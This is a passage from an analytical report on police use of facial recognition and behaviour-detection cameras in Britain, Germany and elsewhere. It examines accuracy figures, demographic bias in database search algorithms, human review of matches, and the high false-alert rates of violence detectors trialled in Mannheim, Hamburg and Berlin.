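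People who claim perfect accuracy usually ignore this problem. Sussex Police described its system as "100 percent" accurate after its cameras scanned 180,000 faces and all 61 alerts in three months proved correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That figure is the share of alerts that were correct, and the force could have achieved it while missing most of the wanted people who walked past. With only 61 alerts, the result is also consistent with a long-run error rate of almost 5% of alerts.

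Police can measure misses by adding people they know to the crowd. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) calls this a Blue Watchlist. A force loads photographs of its own officers or staff into the system, sends them past the cameras and records each pass. The share of passes that trigger a correct alert is the "true recognition rate", which is the same as the TPIR. The Südkreuz trial worked on the same principle, with transponders to record the passes.

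Suppose 20 staff each walk past ten times and the system recognises them on 170 of the 200 passes. The estimated rate is 85%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points if the passes are independent. Passes by the same person aren't independent, because someone with a poor photograph or an unusual hairstyle might be missed all ten times. Adding more people would therefore improve the estimate more than adding passes by the same people.

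A force could easily set too easy a test, because its staff might look towards the cameras out of habit and their photographs may be newer and clearer than many custody images. A better test would include some old photographs and staff of different heights, ages and ethnic backgrounds, and run in rain, darkness and crowds as well as in good conditions. It should also use the same threshold as the real watchlist.

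The College of Policing warns forces and vendors not to focus too much on raising the true recognition rate, because this can produce more false alerts than officers can manage. It asks forces to report both the true recognition rate and the false alert rate to the senior person responsible for the system. If forces also published the true recognition rate beside each deployment's alerts, outsiders could estimate how many people the cameras missed.

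### Can alert records reveal bias?

Alert records are weak evidence about bias because they contain few errors. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were not statistically significant.

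Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of those people were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time. If only a fifth were, it would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Alert counts don't show the crowd's ethnic make-up, so the force would need to estimate it separately.

The watchlist can also affect who gets false alerts. Software is more likely to confuse people who look alike, so if a list contains many young Black men, other young Black men will probably face more false alerts. This could happen even if the software were equally good at distinguishing people in every group. South West Londoner reports that the Metropolitan Police attributes demographic imbalances in its alerts to deployments in crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas. The newspaper objects that the geographic pattern of arrests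 from face recognition doesn't match the pattern of offences across London.

The staged test also produced too few errors to settle the question. The Metropolitan Police has cited it as evidence that the system has no statistically significant bias at thresholds of 0.6 or higher. Fussey objects that this conclusion relies on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. His objection is strong, because a large difference between groups could go undetected with so few errors. The Guardian adds that the testing lasted 34.5 hours in total, which Fussey said was less than in some other countries. However, the test found significantly more false matches for Black volunteers at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, which is a good reason to keep the threshold high.

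Tests in one country may also leave out groups that matter in another. The British results compare Black, Asian and White people, so they don't show how well the software works for Aboriginal Australians. Western Australia's police cited British testing to support their trial, but their summary of the results did not break down alerts or errors by demographic group.

Essex Police paused its deployments of live face recognition because of "potential accuracy and bias risks", according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Essex had identified the risks before the ICO audited it, and in March 2026 the two were still working to address them. The ICO called the risks potential, so the pause alone doesn't establish that the system was biased. The ICO wants all forces to test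 routinely for bias, including bias caused by the choice of people on the watchlist.

Such tests should cover misses as well as false alerts. If a system recognises one group less reliably, people on the watchlist from that group are more likely to walk past unnoticed, and those from other groups are more likely to be stopped. An alert log would not record the misses, but a Blue Watchlist with enough people from each group could reveal the difference.

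### Arrests and crime

Police usually cite arrests as evidence that live face recognition is useful. In the Metropolitan Police's 2026 log, just over half of the alerts led to an arrest and more than a third led to no action. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) had objected to the force's previous results, saying that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

An alert can be correct and useful even if the person isn't wanted. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham flagged a man whom a court had banned from using software that hid his browsing history. He was on the watchlist so that police could check whether he was obeying the order. Officers found that he was using a private browser, and he later went to prison. Under the same policy, police will also stop people who have obeyed their court orders, and an accuracy figure can't show whether those stops are worthwhile.

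The number of arrests also isn't enough to measure the benefit of the cameras. A force would need to know how many arrests the same officers would have made with other methods, and how long those arrests would have taken.

Claims about crime rates have a similar problem. The Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the same period a year earlier. Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports one false alert across 24 operations, during which more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras.

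Removing 170 wanted people from one area could plausibly reduce crime there, but a comparison with the previous year can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes in policing or the local economy. A force could get better evidence by deploying cameras in a random selection of similar town centres and comparing these with the others, where the same number of officers would work without cameras.

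## Who is harmed when photo searches fail, and do human checks catch the errors?

Police also use face recognition after a crime to identify people in photographs. A wrong match can make a suspect of someone whose picture the police already hold. In tests of Britain's national system, false matches were most common in searches for Black women. Officers are supposed to check every match before acting on it, but experiments suggest that people are poor at this task, and inspectors found that some British investigators did too little checking.

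### From probe image to suspect

British police search the Police National Database with an image of a suspect, called a probe image, from a security camera, a phone or social media, according to POST, the British Parliament's research office for science and technology. The database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, most of them custody photographs. Facial recognition software lists the most similar faces, an operator reviews them, and any likely match goes to the investigating officer, who should look for other evidence.

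Police can set the maximum length of the list and a threshold that a face must pass to appear on it. Without a threshold, the software returns its closest matches even when the person isn't in the database.

In the year to March 2026, British police ran 291,341 photo searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures come from *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software and attributes the figures to the police inspectorate. They don't show how many of these possible matches were correct.

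A false match directly affects the person in the database, who may live hundreds of miles from the crime, rather than the person in the probe image. Many people in the database have no conviction, because forces in England and Wales kept their photographs despite a 2012 High Court ruling that this was unlawful. If the software misses the right person, it mainly harms the victim of the crime and any later victims of the offender.

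### Poor images on both sides

Probe images are often dark, blurred or taken from above. In the experiment with computer-generated faces described earlier, blur and low resolution mainly made the software miss people.

The stored photographs can also be poor. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) describes a software fault that left some of Police Scotland's custody photographs below the recommended minimum size of 20 kilobytes. The fault and further compression made a "sizeable portion" of the photographs from 2019 to 2024 unsearchable in the national database. The commissioner did not say how many, and warned that files police could not fully restore might be unreliable.

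This fault can hide offenders and also produce false matches. If a burglar's only custody photograph is unsearchable, the software can still return photographs of innocent people who look like the burglar.

Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24 and got 57 leads (1.5%). The commissioner concluded that the technology was of limited overall use, though it could be valuable in some serious cases. The unsearchable photographs may be one reason for the low rate, but many of the people sought may never have been arrested. The force didn't record enough about its searches to tell. The 1.5% isn't comparable with the 74% above, because it appears to include only leads that passed a human check, while the 74% includes any search that returned a face.

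### Testing the national database's algorithm

The Police National Database uses an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this algorithm commissioned by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The testers reused the still photographs of the London and Cardiff volunteers and the same set of about 180,000 custody images, which is split equally between men and women and among Asian, Black and White people.

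In the 3,513 searches where the volunteer was in the database, the software with no threshold ranked the right person first in 3,510 and second in two, and it couldn't process the last image. The testers also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph excluded, so any face above the threshold was a false match. The table shows how often false matches occurred, and its last row shows how often the software found volunteers who were in the database.

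| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches: Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
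| Correct matches: everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were about 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. That ratio is imprecise because the rate for White women, 0.1%, probably reflects a single search. At 0.70, the ratio was only about five, but the gap between the two rates grew from 10 percentage points to 57. The lower threshold produced far more false matches for Black women, though it could look fairer judged by the ratio alone.

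The strictest threshold, 0.90, removed the false matches, but the software missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. It did worst on Black men, missing 17% of them.

The share of correct matches in this test is close to a best case. The test photographs were generally sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and real probe images are usually worse. The testers also reran 28 searches that had given odd results, after marking the position of the eyes by hand. Police operators can do this too, but they don't know the right answer, so they may not notice that a result is odd.

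The false match rates may also be higher in police use, because the national database is about 90 times the size of the test database. At a threshold of 0.85, the 0.2% rate would rise to about 17%, or one search in six, in a database of that size. This is a rough estimate, because the national database doesn't contain equal numbers of each group.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from IDEMIA to replace Cognitec's and expected to start using it in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports results on the same photographs. The software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Its lowest score for a right match was 3,981 and its highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group. (The two companies use different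 scales.)

The new algorithm also seems fairer when it makes errors. At a threshold that produced false matches in 2% of searches overall, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When Cognitec's overall rate was 2.7%, its rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women.

A Home Office spokesperson said that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". This is true at thresholds where the software made no errors, but not at all others. When the threshold was so strict that the software missed 5% of all volunteers, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

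The error-free range may also disappear in operational use. Blurred probe images would lower the scores of correct matches, and a larger database would contain closer lookalikes. There were no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.08%, which would rise to about 7% in a database 90 times as large. IDEMIA's algorithm is clearly better on good photographs, but police will need to test it on their own probe images to choose a threshold.

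### A stricter threshold and fewer leads

Police leaders knew about the bias in the Cognitec system more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 from an earlier National Physical Laboratory review. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher match threshold but reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

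According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

The documents don't show whether the lost matches were useful. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false match and about 8% of the correct ones. If police searches worked the same way, most of the lost matches were wrong and officers lost little. But if real probe images are much worse than the laboratory's, correct matches may have low scores, and the higher threshold could have removed many of them. Police could find out by repeating searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the offender appears.

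The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. In the year to March 2026, 74% of searches returned a match, which suggests that the threshold was still low.

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm. It added that trained officers reviewed results before anyone took further action. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* similarly reports that police are confident that training and procedures protect the public from the bias. Fussey, who had reviewed the early London trials, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

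The regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### What inspectors and auditors found

The government's defence depends on what officers do with a match, so it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its main findings:

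- Some users uploaded blurred probe images or images that contained several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.
- Some investigators didn't know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it.
- Some didn't always look for enough other evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.
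- The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.
- Forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted.

These problems can compound one another. A search with a blurred probe image may miss the offender, the closest match may then be an image that should have been deleted, and an officer who mistakes the match for evidence may not check it. The inspectorate's "small number of cases" may be an undercount, because inspectors can't find a mistake that nobody recorded. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of these searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why.

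Ben Russell, the face recognition lead for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately. He welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

Audits by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) point to similar weaknesses. The ICO audited photo searches at Leicestershire Police, which wasn't using live face recognition at the time. Across the forces it audited, compliance with data protection rules was lower for photo searches than for live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* quotes the regulator calling compliance "inconsistent overall". The ICO told forces to improve training and senior oversight, keep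 clearer records, obtain images from appropriate sources, and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

Live cameras attract more public criticism than photo searches, but they are also more closely supervised, which may explain the difference between the two. A live deployment happens in public, with a senior officer in charge and often a published log, while a photo search can be done by one officer at a desk. At Police Scotland, 320 people had access to the search function, and the Scottish commissioner found that the force had never audited how they used it.

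### Can reviewers spot a wrong match?

Neither National Physical Laboratory evaluation tested human review, but psychologists have found that reviewers often make mistakes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people lists of possible matches from a system that checks passport applications for fraud. The participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who routinely used the system did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did better by 20 percentage points.

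Checking the results of a photo search is hard because the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different. Larger databases probably make it harder, since they contain more close lookalikes.

Reviewers may also defer to the software. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a decision on whether the pair matched, supposedly from a computer or another person. These volunteers moved their ratings towards that decision, whichever source they thought it came from. Seeing a decision didn't change how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a "match" label made them readier to call any pair a match. A second reviewer is therefore a weaker safeguard if they know the first one's answer.

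Neither experiment measured police work directly. Detectives can take longer over a comparison, and they can check where a suspect was. But the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion, known as automation bias, is a good reason for training, and the Scottish commissioner found that Police Scotland's guidance for users didn't cover this bias.

Even good reviewers wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. If they rejected nine in ten false matches for every group, the share of searches that end in a false match at a threshold of 0.70 would fall from 71.6% to about 7% for Black women and from 8.4% to about 0.8% for White men. The rate for Black women would still be more than eight times the rate for White men. The disparity could grow if reviewers find it harder to tell apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, as people often do.

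### Two mistaken identifications

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after using face recognition to investigate a public-lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams is 6ft 2in and said the man police were looking for was 5ft 6in, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the woman who reported the incident had picked Williams out of a police photo line-up.

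The software made the first error, but the failure to look for independent evidence was more serious. The line-up was not an independent check on the match, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and that resemblance also made a witness more likely to choose him. His height was independent evidence, and it should have counted strongly against the match.

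In the British case, police caught the error before it led to an arrest. Live cameras in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime. Thompson, who took the Metropolitan Police to court, says that officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. The officers could compare him in person with the watchlist photograph, yet by his account he still had to prove that the software was wrong. In a photo search, the person usually can't object until police come to question or arrest them.

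As of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because an officer may not realise that a false match led to an arrest, and without a record of the search, the suspect and the court may not find out either.

### How an average hides the errors

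The Cognitec algorithm's best figure, 99.9%, applies only when the person is in the database, the photograph is good and no threshold is applied. It doesn't count false matches. An average false match rate is more useful, but it depends on who the police search for.

The National Physical Laboratory's recalculated results at a threshold of 0.70 show that the average false match rate depends on the mix of people in the searches. When the laboratory divided the searches equally among the six groups, about 34% returned a false match. When it weighted them to resemble police arrests, most of which are of White men, the average fell to 13%. Both calculations used the same algorithm, and the rate for Black women stayed at 71.6%.

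Black women made up only 1% of those arrests, so their results hardly affected the average, but they accounted for 9% of the false matches that ranked first. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of these false matches. The shares would differ in the national database, which has a different mix of people, but the results for small groups would still hardly affect the average.

To judge whether a photo search system is trustworthy, the public would need to know its error rates for each group, measured on real probe images at the threshold police use, and how often reviewers accept a false match. A force could collect some of this evidence by giving reviewers searches with known answers, including some in which the right person is missing from the list.

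## Can cameras recognise violence and suspicious behaviour in real places?

Software can often detect from a camera image that a railway platform is empty or that someone has entered a closed area. Recognising violence is much harder. Software developed in Mannheim generated about 1,400 alerts in three months when German authorities tried it on a square in Hamburg, and only 11 of them concerned incidents relevant to the police.

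### From video to alert

The Mannheim software comes from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. It finds the people in the video and extracts the positions of their bodies and limbs, which the institute's *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy* calls a "digital skeleton". A neural network then classifies how the skeletons move. If the movement resembles an attack, an alarm sounds at police headquarters. According to Schwarzbeck (2025), in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen*, an officer sees the scene framed by a yellow rectangle, with the live picture beside it, and decides whether to send a patrol.

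An error at any step affects the later ones. If a tree hides an attacker's arm, the skeleton may lack the movement the classifier needs. In a dense crowd, the software may not be able to tell one person's limbs from another's. Markus Müller, who leads the project for Fraunhofer, acknowledged at a hearing in Berlin's parliament that the system doesn't capture everything in such places, and said police could add cameras where necessary (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73*, 2026).

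Müller argued that stick figures protect privacy because they have no sex, skin colour or origin. They may also help the software work in a new place, since clothing and background no longer matter once it has found the joints. But they leave out facial expressions, voices and objects, which people use to tell a fight from a game.

Developers also have few real attacks to learn from. In the first ten months of 2023, Mannheim officers watching ordinary video screens noticed 552 incidents of interest to the police. They sent patrols to 334, of which 185 involved a suspected crime. These figures come from the interior ministry's answers to members of the state parliament, in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023). Mannheim had roughly 70 cameras, so each recorded fewer than three of these suspected crimes on average,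 and not all of them were assaults.

### Tests on recorded video

Long before the German trials, researchers had trouble building systems that could recognise much simpler behaviour in real footage. From 2008 to 2017, NIST included a surveillance task in TRECVID, its annual series of video-analysis tests. Teams received recordings from five cameras at London's Gatwick Airport and had to find events such as a person running, pointing, embracing someone or putting down an object. The scoring combined misses and false alarms so that a perfect system would get 0 and a system that never raised an alert would get 1. Many entries scored close to 1 or above it.

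The Gatwick teams trained and tested their systems on footage from the same cameras, so a change of location can't explain the poor scores. The events were brief, the terminal was crowded, and passengers often blocked the view. Training on operational data therefore doesn't solve the problem on its own. But the teams' methods are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to what current video models can do.

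*Bus Violence*, which introduced the acted fights on a moving bus described earlier, also tested how detectors trained on general violence datasets performed in this new location. They performed only moderately, which the paper attributed to the difficulty of transferring what they had learned. A bus differs from a street in its lighting, vibration and the closeness of its passengers. But the fights were also acted, so the test can't separate the effect of the bus from that of the acting, or show how the detectors would perform on a real assault on a bus.

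### Eight years of testing in Mannheim

Baden-Württemberg set up the Mannheim project in December 2018 and planned to finish it in five years. Automatic analysis began in April 2019 on part of one shopping street. A document published by the freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat (2019) describes the system used there as a first stage of development. AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police* cites Müller as saying that officers initially switched the feature off because it flagged so many movements.

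By December 2023, the software was still not ready for the market, and the ministry extended the project by three years, to November 2026. It attributed the delay to a lack of public training data, the pandemic, and the police's own videos, which took longer than expected to prepare. Müller later put more weight on the pandemic, saying that well over half of the original project period had been practically lost to lockdowns, when developers couldn't enter police headquarters to update the software.

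In its 2023 account of the results, the ministry called the system "very reliable and robust". That is hard to accept, because in the same answer the ministry explained that the police used the alerts only to develop the software and kept no standardised record of them. It therefore couldn't say how many incidents the software had detected or how many of its alerts were relevant. Officers were still finding incidents by watching the screens, and the ministry had no experience of the software in real operation.

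The number of cameras the police have connected has since risen from 40 in February 2025 to 46 that October and 59 of 72 by August 2026, according to Kurz's *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (2026). The ministry again reported good progress without giving an error rate in *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). It also said the police were testing a "black monitor", which stays dark until the software detects something, alongside the ordinary screens.

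The black monitor could protect the privacy of passers-by, because officers would see them only after an alert. But it would also make missed detections more serious. At present, an officer watching the ordinary screens may still notice a fight that the software fails to detect. If the black monitor replaced those screens, officers would not see that fight on camera.

The police could use the current arrangement to measure how many attacks the software misses. Officers at the ordinary screens record hundreds of incidents a year, and the police could check how many of the attacks among them also triggered an alert. The officers would have to work without seeing the alerts, or the two counts wouldn't be independent. This check would omit attacks that both the officers and the software missed, but it would give the public a first estimate of the detection rate.

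The only public indication of the error rate is an earlier police statement, quoted by Kurz, that the daily rate was still "in the lower double-digit range". Kurz takes this to mean that perhaps 10% or 20% of alerts were false, but it could also mean 10 or 20 false alerts a day. The police didn't answer questions from Kurz's publication, the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org, about the number of alerts in 2025 or how well the software copes with blocked views and changing light. They told a local newspaper about one correct alert for a scene partly hidden by a bush, but that doesn't show how often the software fails in such conditions.

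Kurz wrote in *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* (November 2026) that the police couldn't name a single case in which the software had solved or prevented a crime. Netzpolitik.org campaigns against this kind of surveillance, but the police could easily answer the criticism by publishing their results. The ministry has promised an evaluation involving scientists for early 2027.

Politicians haven't waited for evidence that behaviour analysis works in real places. In May 2026, the parties forming Baden-Württemberg's new government agreed to combine it with face recognition in Mannheim and two other cities, according to *Kameras sollen prüfen, wer und wie brav du bist* (Schwarzbeck, 2026).

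### Police officers as actors

In 2020, the Mannheim project filmed 136 scenes from a script. Police officers have kept acting out attacks since then. By August 2026 they had made about 2,000 films, and they plan to make 10,000. The project also trains on some real incidents. Müller told AlgorithmWatch that the police had sent footage of a man slapping a woman's buttocks, which he called "a very distinctive movement".

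The officers act out scenes at the sites where the software will run. A shopkeeper told AlgorithmWatch about seeing plain-clothes officers get out of police vans in 2019 and stage fights in front of the new cameras. Footage recorded this way has the right camera angles, backgrounds and distances, which a studio recording would lack. *Videobasierte Vandalismuserkennung* (Hartenstein, 2025) describes the same approach at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where researchers recorded experimental videos of vandalism to develop a graffiti detector.

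However, the officers can't safely hit one another as hard as an attacker would. The police treat the films as classified, but a museum in Mannheim shows one of them. *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) describes the officers in that film as sluggish and their punches and kicks as restrained. One clip may not represent the other 2,000. But if many are like it, the software could learn to recognise slow, clearly visible blows and miss a sudden attack in which people grab each other and fall. Filming another 8,000 scenes would add variety but might not make the movements more realistic.

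The developers have also trained one version of the software partly on 3D models. The ministry expected this to make its predictions more reliable, but gave no comparison with the previous version.

Alerts from real use provide further training data, because officers mark whether each one was correct. This should help the software avoid repeating its false alarms. It helps much less with missed attacks, because officers don't mark incidents that triggered no alert. Over the years, the software could therefore give fewer false alarms without getting any better at finding violence.

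### Why a hug can look like strangling

Müller told the Berlin hearing that the network learns to recognise three acts: hitting, kicking and strangling. The Mannheim software also has to recognise harmless movements so that it can tell these acts from ordinary behaviour. The police say the movements it should recognise include standing, walking, running, cycling, staggering, dancing, sitting, carrying things and hugging.

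Hugging is especially hard to tell apart from strangling, because in both, one person stands close to another and puts their arms around the other's upper body or neck. A camera also turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture, so hands resting on someone's shoulders can appear to be at their throat. The main difference between the two acts is the pressure of the hands, which a stick figure doesn't show.

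A child kicking a football can make much the same leg movement as a person kicking someone on the ground. Software that analyses only human skeletons can't use the ball to tell the two actions apart.

Müller said that flagging hugs isn't necessarily a problem, because a stranger might hug someone against their will, and an officer should take a look. This does happen, but the software can't identify unwanted hugs from arm movements. Officers would have to check every flagged hug, nearly all of them harmless, and on a busy square this could take up much of the time the system is meant to save.

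Matthias Marx, who spoke at the hearing for the Chaos Computer Club, argued that these systems have to recognise intention, for which no sensor exists. Someone running for a bus may look the same as someone fleeing. This objection is strongest for vague categories such as suspicious behaviour and weaker for a punch, which is visible whatever the reason for it. Müller himself rejected the idea of detecting "atypical" movement and doubted that anyone could define it.

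### What happened in Hamburg

Hamburg's police ran a rare test of whether such software works in a new place. In July 2023, they connected software trained in Mannheim to four existing cameras on Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. The developers did no additional training. The project lasted six months, three for planning and three for the test.

Marx told the hearing that the test generated about 1,400 alerts, 11 of which were relevant to the police. Philipp Knopp, a social scientist at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the test, gave similar figures and said that only one alert involved a suspected crime. On Marx's numbers, the precision was 0.8%. Officers received about 15 alerts a day but, on average, fewer than one relevant alert a week.

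According to Knopp, the Hamburg police don't consider these figures very valid. Officers sorted the alerts into relevant to the police, "technically" relevant and completely irrelevant, but Knopp said these categories needed proper definitions. If the software correctly recognised a playful kick, for example, one officer might count the alert as technically relevant and another as irrelevant. The software may therefore have misread the movement in well under 99% of alerts. But an alert about a game of football is still a false alarm for an officer deciding whether to send a patrol, even if the software recognised the movements correctly.

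The result also doesn't show how much accuracy the software lost when it moved from Mannheim to Hansaplatz, because nobody has published the same figures for Mannheim. The software may have been just as imprecise there. The test also doesn't show how many attacks the software missed on Hansaplatz.

The officers Knopp's team interviewed said that the false alerts involved hugs, children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying down. Someone sitting and dangling their legs could apparently set off an alert too. Some of these don't fit Müller's description of a system that responds only to hitting, kicking and strangling. The system in Hamburg had a wider task, since the announcement of the test in Euro Security also listed pushing and groups of onlookers forming, but this doesn't explain the alerts about people with prams.

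The errors don't affect everyone equally. Homeless people spend much of their time on Hansaplatz and are the most likely to lie down there, so they would attract more police attention without doing anything wrong. Knopp added that nobody yet knows the risks for people with disabilities, who may move in ways that are rare in the training data.

The police still decided to continue. Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance* reports that they planned a two-year project with Fraunhofer to develop the technology, and would consider adding more cameras. Hamburg also changed its law to allow training on footage from the square. This second phase began in September 2025. Local training may well reduce the false alerts, but a city that needs it can't just install a finished product, and people can no longer use the square without footage of them possibly being used for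 training.

### How few false alerts would be acceptable?

At the hearing, Marx used Berlin's Alexanderplatz to show how accurate such a system would have to be. According to press reports he cited, Berlin wanted three out of four alerts to be correct. He assumed that at least 100,000 people cross the square each day and that 100 to 1,000 real incidents occur among them.

The table treats each person as one scene and assumes the software catches every incident. The last row adds a quieter day with a single incident.

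| Real incidents per day | False alerts allowed per day | Share of harmless scenes that may trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 333 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 33 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.0003%, or one in 300,000 |

Marx said that current research on real data doesn't come close to the necessary rates. His assumptions also favoured the software. Mannheim's officers noticed fewer than two relevant incidents a day across all their cameras, so the last row is probably more realistic for assaults on a single square. The software would also have to judge far more than 100,000 scenes, because each person passes several cameras.

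A less demanding target could still be useful. Fifteen false alerts a day on one square are tolerable if officers can dismiss each one in a few seconds and the software catches most attacks. At the same rate per camera, however, Mannheim's 59 connected cameras would generate more than 200 false alerts a day.

Müller and Marx also disagreed about how officers would react to false alerts. Marx warned of automation bias. Müller replied that Mannheim's officers don't trust the alerts blindly, because they would soon tire of sending patrols to places where nothing was happening. Knopp thought that officers were sceptical now because they knew the technology made mistakes, and that this might change as it matured. His team couldn't observe the officers at work, since the police refused access to the control room.

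### Berlin's AI-generated fights

Berlin chose a different supplier and a different source of training data. Its police began automated analysis with 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in the Kreuzberg district, in late October 2026 (Schwarzbeck, *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, 2026). The software comes from Staige, and the city put its investment at this site at almost €1.9 million (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften*, 2026).

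Staige trained its software on some real scenes but mostly on AI-generated videos. A spokesperson said the generated videos enlarge the training set systematically, comply with data protection rules and remove the need for footage from the site. Generating them also costs far less than having police officers stage fights.

The three sample clips on Staige's website contain obvious mistakes. Schwarzbeck found that the people in them don't seem to touch each other as they fight. Tram doors open while the tram is moving, and some passengers smile and wave at the surveillance camera. The lack of contact is a worse flaw than the open doors, because contact between bodies is part of what the software needs to learn.

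Heiko Paulheim, a professor of data science in Mannheim, compared this to training software on children's drawings of cats and then using it on photographs. He said such software would always perform worse than software trained on photographs. A video generator that learned from YouTube might also produce too much action, too much good lighting and too many young, attractive people, as well as stereotypes such as the dark-skinned attacker.

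The comparison with drawings probably exaggerates the problem, since generated videos look much more like real ones than a child's drawing looks like a cat. Software trained on a mixture of real and generated fights might also work better than software trained only on the few real ones. The risk of stereotypes depends on the software's design. If it reduces people to stick figures, skin colour should have little direct effect, but unnatural movements in the generated videos would matter more. Staige's clips don't show how its software represents people.

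The Berlin police plan to improve the system with their own data. Oliver Türpe, their chief digital officer, told the hearing that officers would probably mark each alert as relevant or not, and that only the scenes from these alerts would be used for further training. As in Mannheim, this would correct false alerts but leave out the attacks that the software missed.

### Easier tasks in stations

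Transport operators have tried similar software on a wider range of events, some of them much easier to recognise. Hamburg's metro operator, Hochbahn, tested it at Barmbek and Baumwall stations on five events: a person on the tracks, a person lying down, an overcrowded platform, an empty platform and a physical fight.

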